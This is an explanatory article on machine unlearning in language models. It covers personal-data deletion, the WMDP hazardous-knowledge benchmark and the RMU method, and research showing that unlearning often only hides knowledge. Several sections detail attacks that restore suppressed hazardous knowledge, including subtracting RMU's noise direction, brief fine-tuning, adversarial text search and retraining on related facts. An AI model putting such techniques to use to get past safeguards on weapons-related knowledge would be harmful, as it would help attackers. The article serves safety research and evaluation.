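# Unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models, and what it shows about removing personal data

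## What machine unlearning is, and why both privacy and safety want it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the effect of chosen training data or knowledge. Computer scientists first proposed it largely so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. AI safety researchers later took it up to rid language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. The two groups use the same term and many of the same methods, but it is less clear whether they share a goal.

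### How a fact gets into a model

Dorota Wils is an invented person who has never been in the news. Her choir once posted a birthday greeting on its website with her full date of birth, 14 June 1968, and an AI company copied the page along with much of the web. The company then used the page in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

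In pretraining, a program gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. The program compares the prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the right word slightly more probable. A large model has billions of weights, and each adjustment changes many of them by tiny amounts. When the program reaches the choir's page, it makes "1968" slightly more probable after "Dorota Wils" and "14 June", but no single weight holds the date. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe weights as a store of statistical relationships, unlike the records in a database, though for some passages those relationships are strong enough that the model can output the text word for word.

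Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in small models trained on invented biographies. They adapted a design from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), with 100,000 made-up people, 67,200 possible birth dates and questions such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" Learning went through three phases. The models first picked up general statistics, such as how common each answer is. Their progress then stalled, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people. After that, they began to link particular facts to particular names. The researchers tested each model on sentences about a person that it had not seen before, so a correct prediction meant that it had learned the fact rather than just memorized a string of words.

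Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier work that gives a rough picture of how a language model recalls facts. Early layers combine the pieces of a name into one internal representation, later layers work somewhat like a lookup table for it, and a final step picks out the attribute the sentence calls for. Activations carry this information. They are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text, so they change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed between conversations.

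So if the company deletes the choir's page from its disks, the model doesn't change, because training is over and the model runs without the page. An engineer can't simply subtract the page's contribution either. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, lists several obstacles. Nobody knows well how one item affects the weights, and the best estimates take a lot of computation. Training also draws its data in random order, and every update builds on all the earlier ones, so without the choir's page, each later update would have started from slightly different weights.

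A chatbot can also produce Dorota's birthday because she typed it in last week. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the weights from the text of the current conversation and from the logs and profiles that a product keeps outside the model. Unlearning is meant for information in the weights, since a company can delete a profile like any other record.

### From the right to be forgotten to bioweapons

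The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang argued in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that a system that forgets a piece of data should also forget its "lineage", meaning everything the system has derived from it. One motive was privacy. Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014 under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court, but removing raw data does not change what a model has already computed from it. Another motive was security, since an attacker can slip bad examples into a malware detector's training data. Cao and Yang also wanted recommendations to recover from mistakes. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and his phone kept showing him news about it after he deleted the search.

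They rewrote a learning algorithm so that it depended on a small number of sums over the training examples. To forget an example, one subtracts its terms from those sums and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Pretraining a language model doesn't reduce to a few sums, so the technique doesn't apply to it.

Soon afterwards, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR. Article 17 gives people "the right to obtain from the controller the erasure of personal data", where the controller is the organisation in charge of the data. What this requires of a trained model is still disputed. The technical concern is clearer. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that deleting personal information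 from databases is not enough, because models may have memorized it.

Safety researchers want unlearning for a different reason. A developer's main protection against misuse has been refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place. It is a form of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get past the refusal and give access to that knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method called RMU. They argued that unlearning would make a jailbreak pointless because the model would lack the knowledge the attacker wanted.

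Keeping dangerous text out of pretraining may not remove the need for unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judged it nearly impossible to discard all such text from datasets as large as those used for pretraining. Li and colleagues added that an attacker may put the information back by fine-tuning.

### The ideal of a model that never saw the data

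Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set contains texts whose content the model should lose, and the retain set contains texts on which its behavior should not change. For Dorota, the forget set is the choir's page and the retain set is everything else. In safety work, the forget set might be papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and the retain set might be general biology texts.

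The ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one that the developer has retrained from scratch without the forget set. Stating this exactly takes some care, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data give different weights. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

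where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained only on the retain set, $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution of each, and $\tau$ is the gap one is willing to tolerate. If the two distributions over weights match perfectly, this is exact unlearning. Anything looser is approximate, and researchers may choose to measure the gap in the models' outputs instead of their weights.

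A developer can always reach the ideal by retraining the model without the data. For a large language model, that means discarding an enormously expensive training run to remove one birthday greeting, then doing it again for the next request. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer could collect requests and retrain once for each batch. The developer would still face many retraining runs and would need to have kept the original data.

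Some exact methods require less computation than full retraining. The best known, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains on each one separately, so a deletion request means retraining only the shard that contained the data. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, SISA's overhead is too high for large language models. Developers also have to adopt it before training begins, so it can't be applied to an existing model. Mathematical guarantees that an unlearned model is close to a retrained one are also impractical for large language models, according to *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026).

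That leaves approximate methods, which change the finished model. Most fine-tune it to perform worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. Some lower the probability of sentences in the forget set. Others scramble the activations that such texts produce, overwrite a fact with a different one, or train the model to answer "I don't know". The think tank FPF (2025) distinguishes methods that try to remove information from the weights from suppression, which stops information from reaching the user. The two can look identical to a user, because the question goes unanswered in both cases.

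It is also harder to specify what to remove on the safety side. The choir's page is a single document, and one can imagine a training run without it. "How to make a virus more transmissible" is a topic scattered over many papers and textbooks, and someone has to decide how much ordinary virology to remove with it. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data, and would call much of the safety work suppression. They seem right that guarantees require a definite forget set, because without one nobody can say which retrained model the unlearned one should resemble. Researchers still use the term for both.

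### Three things "forgotten" can mean

Suppose Dorota writes to the company, and it replies that its model has forgotten her date of birth. The company could mean any of three things.

The company may mean that the model does not output the date, and that anyone who asks for it gets a refusal, a wrong answer or nothing useful. Refusal training can achieve this, and so can a product filter that blocks her name without changing any of the model's weights. The evidence is limited to the prompts somebody thought to try, so a question in Polish or a request to complete the choir's greeting might still produce the date.

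A stronger claim is that the date is no longer in the weights. If so, no prompt, inspection of the activations or further training on unrelated text would recover the date more often than guessing does. Guesses can be quite good, since a first name is a clue to a person's generation. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a model trained on other phone numbers may produce a particular number even after a developer has removed every text containing it. The test is whether anything specific to Dorota remains. It is hard to show convincingly that nothing does, since a failed search may only mean that the searcher used the wrong tools.

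Or the company may mean that the model is the same as if it had never seen the choir's page. This is the retraining ideal, and it can give a different result from the other two, which Dorota might not expect. If a genealogy site in the retain set also lists her birthday, a model retrained without the choir's page may well output 14 June 1968. The unlearning would have succeeded by this standard without giving Dorota what she wanted. Yoon and colleagues accept that the model *should* be able to answer in this case, because the fact is in data that nobody asked to remove.

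The reverse can also happen. The date may be gone, but the model may still behave differently from one never trained on her data, for instance by producing gibberish in response to her name instead of a plausible guess. That difference can reveal information. Shrishak warns that someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may deduce which data the developer deleted. In a related attack, called membership inference, someone works out whether a given record was in a model's training data. This hardly matters for a choir's birthday greeting, but it matters for a clinic's patient list, where the fact that someone is on the list is itself private.

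Many evaluations check only whether a model fails to answer questions about the forget set. Yoon and colleagues object that a low score cannot show that the model is equivalent to one retrained without that set, because the retrained model might get some of the questions right. They also point out that a model that refuses every question would get the best score.

### Who is trying to get the information back

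How much information must be removed depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what access they have to the model.

An attacker who can only send prompts sees the model's output and perhaps the probabilities behind it. They can rephrase, jailbreak and automate thousands of attempts, but the provider runs the model and can add filters or close the account. A defence works against this attacker if none of these attempts gets the answer, even if the information is still in the weights.

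Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy without seeing its weights. The customer can try to train away the model's refusals or reteach it what unlearning removed. But Li and colleagues rely on the provider being able to apply unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before deploying the model.

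Attackers can steal a model's weights, but they usually have them because the developer released them as open weights, which anyone can download, inspect and train further. An attacker with the weights can read the activations, remove parts of the network and fine-tune on any data, in private and for as long as it takes. The developer cannot control this or recall the copy. Li and colleagues state that their work does not address relearning in open models. Łucki and colleagues assume that the attacker has this access and also a copy of the original model. They do so because full access helps show whether knowledge has left the weights or has only become harder to reach, and this reason applies even to models that stay on a company's servers.

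Dorota's birthday and a virology protocol enter a model by the same process, and developers try to remove them with many of the same tools. But Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable application of unlearning, because it targets specific, identifiable data points, while safety requires controlling broad capabilities. A birthday may therefore be easier to remove. Still, even a fact from a single page ends up spread over many weights, so if dangerous knowledge proves hard to remove, personal data may be too.

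## The case for removal: the WMDP benchmark and the RMU method

Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that no jailbreak can extract knowledge a model lacks. The argument also covers customers who fine-tune the model, because the provider can unlearn again after every round of training.

Unlearning also removes some knowledge that virologists and security engineers need. Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model, while approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, get the original under strict rules. The provider then has to verify who these people are and what they intend, which is hard. Li and colleagues expected the trade-off to be better in biology than in cybersecurity, where defenders use most of the same knowledge as attackers. A model can probably lose the history of bioweapons programmes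 without becoming much worse at countermeasures.

This plan could stop people who only send prompts even if the knowledge stayed in the weights. But Li and colleagues made the stronger claim that the knowledge is gone, and set out to test that too.

### What the benchmark measures

In early 2024, AI companies and governments mostly kept their tests of dangerous capabilities private, and each test covered a few narrow scenarios. Li and colleagues wanted a public test that any researcher could use, but a good public test of how to build weapons would itself help people build them.

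The WMDP questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some of it is a precursor, such as research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before designing new ones. Some is closely related, such as chemistry just short of the most sensitive procedures. Some concerns components, since a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and each can be the subject of separate questions. This design assumes that a model that loses the surrounding knowledge will lose the dangerous knowledge as well.

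WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists based the questions on threat models that follow an attack through its stages, for example from scouting a computer network to staying hidden inside it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and in biology and chemistry two more judged whether it revealed anything sensitive.

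Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reached the same view after reviewing the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. WMDP was among the three public benchmarks that the companies used most, but models had largely saturated it, and Ho and Berg thought many of its questions resembled those in a science quiz. They suggest this is because its designers wanted a tool for unlearning research more than a measure of practical laboratory skill.

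Developers still report WMDP scores. In 2024 GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0%, 90.1% and 85.3%, yet the company judged the model below its own safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions, cautions that they don't test whether a model would help in a conversation or carry out a task with several steps. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that WMDP tests only recall. This limitation matters a good deal for judging how dangerous a model is, but less for unlearning, which aims to remove recall.

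### How RMU works

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the activations inside a model instead of training it to give particular answers. An engineer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Before training, a program draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed from then on. Multiplying it by a chosen number $c$ gives a target. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations at one layer towards that target:

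$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $t$ is one of its $L_f$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ stands for the activations of the model being trained. The formula gives the average squared distance between these activations and the target.

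Suppose a layer has two activations per token instead of the thousands in a real model. Let $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. If a hazardous word produces activations of $(1, 2)$, the forget loss is $(1-6)^2 + (2-8)^2 = 61$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

On harmless text, training holds the activations close to those of the frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

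RMU minimises the forget and retain losses together, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the harmless text counts. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200. Suppose a harmless word gave $(1, 2)$ in the original model and now gives $(1.5, 2)$. The retain loss is 0.25, which multiplied by 1,200 adds 300 to the total, far more than the 61 from the hazardous word. The model can therefore lower its total loss only by learning to treat the two kinds of text differently.

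The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ makes little difference. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards what a novice's activations might look like. Li and colleagues then found that the effect came from making the activations larger, which leaves the later layers unable to process them. They therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one. They measure the loss at a single early layer (the seventh in Zephyr) and update only that layer and the two before it. The method therefore needs little compute, which helps a provider that has to repeat it for every customer's fine-tuned copy.

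The biology forget set consists of the research papers the specialists used to write the questions, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. RMU never trains on the questions themselves. Li and colleagues collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because texts too similar to the forget set partly retaught the model what RMU was removing.

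### What RMU removed, and what else it damaged

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. The largest, Mixtral-8x7B, has about 47 billion weights. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench measures how well a model converses.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
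| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The three older methods Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr did much worse. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered the score only to 43.8% and severely damaged the model's ability to converse, leaving it with an MT-Bench score of 1.43. RMU was also fairly selective. Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, as they did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

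The average MMLU score hides some damage. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary exam material, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, or about chance. Computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%, while college biology fell by only about five points. When Li and colleagues unlearned law in a separate trial, the score on the related subject of jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They attribute the damage to the retain set, which contained only general Wikipedia text and so gave RMU no basis for separating hazardous virology from introductory virology.

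A test-taker who knows no biology can also score well above the 25% baseline. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with RMU's 31%. They built a stricter version by dropping the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. RMU's low scores may be partly because the model can no longer handle multiple-choice questions at all, rather than because it doesn't know the answers.

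In addition to scoring the unlearned model on the benchmark, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd text to add to a prompt. The attack got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps, whereas the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. This test used only one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity.

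To see whether unlearning also affected more dangerous knowledge, the researchers tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, at least for other multiple-choice questions written through the same process.

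Li and colleagues concluded from the probes that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", but elsewhere in the paper they write that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They also fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. They treat this as outside their threat model. The experiment can't show whether the knowledge had remained in the model, because the forget set contains the material and fine-tuning could have taught it again.

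### Clearing the noise

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a July 2024 research note by Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, compares the original Zephyr with the RMU version on the same hazardous prompts, without retraining either model. Their activations match until the layer that RMU targets, where the RMU model's activations suddenly become much larger. It looked as if the RMU model was adding one large noise vector whenever the topic was hazardous, and the later layers then produced nonsense.

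If so, one can subtract the noise. Arditi estimated its direction by averaging the difference between the two models' activations, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and then removed the part of the activations along that direction. In the two-number example, suppose RMU has moved the activations on a hazardous word to $(6.8, 7.4)$. The forget loss is now 1, so the training has nearly succeeded by RMU's own measure. Removing everything along $(0.6, 0.8)$ takes away $(6, 8)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. A real layer has thousands of directions and only one or two are full of noise, so the rest can still carry a lot of information.

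With the noise gone, the model wrote coherent answers again, although some were wrong. It regained about 71% of its lost biology score and about 45% of its lost cybersecurity score. The same rates of recovery applied to Li and colleagues' figures for Zephyr would give scores of roughly 54% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity.

Arditi and Chughtai interpret the part of the lost biology score that did not come back as deeper removal. They guess that RMU makes neurons that used to help with hazardous topics write noise instead, so the neurons' original contribution is lost even after someone removes the noise. Their first attempts to check this were inconclusive. The unrecovered part could also be knowledge that a cruder or better attack would reach, and Łucki and colleagues later tried several attacks. The 71% is therefore best taken as a lower limit on how much of the lost score RMU had only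 hidden.

A WMDP co-author replied in the comments that their paper had mostly considered an attacker who fine-tunes through a provider's service, after which the provider applies unlearning. Such an attacker cannot edit activations, so the finding doesn't break the defence that Li and colleagues proposed. A later comment added that the paper itself had shown RMU failing against people who have the weights. In the first reply, the co-author also admitted being unsure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking", the name of a newer method that builds on RMU, might describe it better. That doubt seems fair. There is still a case for unlearning just before serving as a safeguard that is hard to get around from outside, but much less reason to think it produces a model that lacks the knowledge.

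### RMU's successors and its rivals

Researchers still use RMU as a starting point and WMDP as a test. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new method on WMDP. Some have adjusted RMU's target. AdapRMU, a variant used as a baseline in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), sets $c$ according to how large the activations already are. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned and also did better on a test of truthful answers.

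Other work has tried to make RMU's unlearning last. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), RMU makes much of its change along the directions in which activations vary most, where further training easily reverses it. The paper's variant restricts unlearning to the remaining directions. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the model, removes those parts, and uses RMU only to clean up what is left.

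Work on pretraining poses the bigger challenge to RMU. Li and colleagues had objected to filtering dangerous text out of the training data, arguing that an attacker could put it back by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data, then fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards, such as circuit breaking, added after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines chosen knowledge to a removable set of weights during pretraining, and reports that the resulting models also withstand fine-tuning better than conventionally unlearned ones.

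Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, which was that it could stop models from using hazardous information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered correctly. Circuit breaking blocked those answers because it scrambles activations on hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

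## The case that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it

Arditi and Chughtai had shown that much of RMU's effect is noise that someone with the weights can subtract. Łucki and colleagues asked more broadly whether unlearning differs from refusal training at all. If unlearning also leaves the knowledge in place for jailbreaks to recover, it loses its main advantage over refusal training.

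### Is unlearning different from refusal training?

Łucki and colleagues compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. Łucki and colleagues made the second with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to give hazardous answers a lower probability than the original model did. They made the third, a refusal-trained baseline, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Here the model was trained to favour a refusal over the correct answer to a hazardous question.

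A model can refuse a question even though its weights still hold the answer, so the researchers ignored what each model would have written and checked which of the four options it gave the highest probability. They also gave themselves full access to the weights. They reasoned that if knowledge returns without being taught again, it was never removed. By this standard, unlearning fails if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on text almost unrelated to the hazardous topic.

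They read answers from intermediate layers, edited activations, removed small groups of weights, searched for text that disrupts the protection, and fine-tuned the models briefly. Fine-tuning on just ten examples from outside the forget set had these effects on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%:

| Method | Before (%) | After ten examples (%) | Share of loss regained | MMLU before the attack (original 58.1%) |
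|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% | 49.7 |

RMU had lowered the score by 34.5 points, and fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored 31.7 of them, or 92%. On a test of 1,273 questions, that is about 400 more right answers, far too many for ten such examples to have taught. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. A customer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose could therefore restore the knowledge by accident. Li and colleagues' plan to unlearn again after every customer's fine-tuning would cover this case.

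Editing the activations worked even better on RMU, raising accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, without changing any weights. Arditi and Chughtai's simpler version reached 54.2%. Reading the intermediate layers got only 31.8% from RMU. Li and colleagues had found much the same with their probes and took it as a sign that RMU does more than mask information. But the other attacks recovered answers from the same model, so a failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge is gone.

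Li and colleagues had also reported that an automated search for adversarial text failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU's noise and reached a multiple-choice score of 53.9%. But those models' written answers were often wrong and overconfident, so the score probably overstates how much help an attacker would get.

NPO held up best in most of the tests, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. It also lowered the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. The researchers concluded that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training, which seems right for RMU but a little strong for NPO. Still, the NPO model fully recovered the knowledge after training on 1,000 unrelated examples, which suggests that NPO had mostly made it harder to reach.

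### What it would take for a fact to be gone

A failed attack may have been too weak, and fine-tuning on the forget set may teach the model the facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) looked for a test that avoids both problems and began by defining removal.

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949, where a developer trains the same model on the same texts with that one date changed, then unlearns it. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which world a model came from. The weights may differ by chance, but not in any way that depends on the date. Formally, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning process,

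$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the exact year would not change that.

### Retraining on T

Nobody can train large models in alternative worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning with a procedure called retraining on T (RTT). It needs a set of independent facts, where knowing all but one doesn't help anyone guess the last. Two of their facts are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980.

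They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Suppose the Spanish date is in T and the Pac-Man date is in V. The first gives no clue to the second, so if the model now gets the Pac-Man date right, that date must still have been in its weights. Retraining can bring it back because unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, and training that undoes the suppression for T tends to undo it for V as well. Because T doesn't reveal V, the tester can also retrain on hundreds of facts without teaching the model the answers it will be tested on.

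Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and wrote four sets of four-option questions:

- Years covers events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU is the general knowledge test, regrouped into ten categories that have little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, after an aggressive filter for overlap.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

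They used 628 questions for T and 157 for V each time. They tested RMU, gradient difference, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse while maintaining its predictions on the retain set. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, since unlearning ought to remove a fact in every format.

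Their main measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. RTT still brought back most of the dates in Years when the researchers turned RMU up past the 5% limit, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing. RMU left most of the targeted facts in place even at a strength that ruined the rest of the model, so the 5% limit doesn't explain its failure to remove them.

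### The birthdays that did not come back

Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. These lower rates do not mean that up to a third of the knowledge survived.

Suppose the original model scores 90% on V after RTT and an unlearned model scores 31.5%. The recovery rate is 31.5/90, or 35%. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model is only 6.5 points above guessing, which is 10% of the original model's 65. Even 10% is probably too high, because Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. A recovery rate of 35% can therefore mean that almost none of the knowledge is left.

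The same correction changes the main result much less. With the original model scoring 90%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 79.2%, which is still 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that later training can easily reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from pretraining, which matters for privacy tests built on invented people. But the evidence comes from the corrected version of a single dataset. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information. After a peer reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and RTT no longer recovered the information.

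### How far to trust the test

RTT might work only when unlearning has suppressed a whole category at once, such as all birthdays. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew would still contain the facts after unlearning. They taught it invented people's birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Other birthdays formed the retain set, so the model had to lose some dates while still giving others. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retain set. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

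They are unsure how well this applies to suppression that nobody engineered. They also accept that RTT could miss facts if unlearning suppressed each one in a different part of the network, because training on T might then not improve accuracy on V. A high score after RTT is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a low score, including the one on birthdays, is weaker evidence that it is gone.

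RTT also can't test whether a skill has been removed, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into parts that don't help in learning each other. The same is probably true of much of what makes a virologist capable. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, because knowledge that no attacker can reach does no harm. But they argue that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and that researchers tend to overestimate it.

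### The same methods, tested again

Later results support the conclusion that the unlearning methods tested in 2024 hide knowledge instead of removing it. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on 1,000 harmless examples restored target knowledge in most models unlearned with common methods, including RMU and NPO. NPO also appears to remove less than it first seemed to. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), an NPO version of Zephyr went from 26% to 63% on WMDP biology after relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, almost matching the original model's score. With an added training method, it reached only 36%. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that every earlier method they tried failed under ordinary fine-tuning on the hazardous topic, although such fine-tuning also reteaches the topic.

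*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) adds that models unlearned with the methods that look best before relearning tend to recover the most knowledge after it. It also reports that three unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 points, but unlearning had damaged them so badly that they could do very little. Low recovery is evidence for a method only if the model still works.

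*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides the best evidence against extending the 2024 conclusion to all unlearning. It reports RTT results on Llama-3.1-8B for RMU and for a combination of newer techniques. The combination pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values. Unlike RMU, it mostly avoids pushing them in directions that relearning easily reverses. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and then after RTT.

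| Questions | Original model (%) | RMU (%) | Newer combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

RMU regained about 62% of what it had lost in biology and about 90% in the other two subjects. The combination stayed close to guessing, and it lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points, compared with 8 to 20 for RMU. So removing facts from a finished model may be possible after all. But the paper concentrates on relearning and leaves jailbreaks to future work. Because RTT can miss facts, researchers should attack these models with methods designed for them, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU, before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

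### Starting from fresh weights

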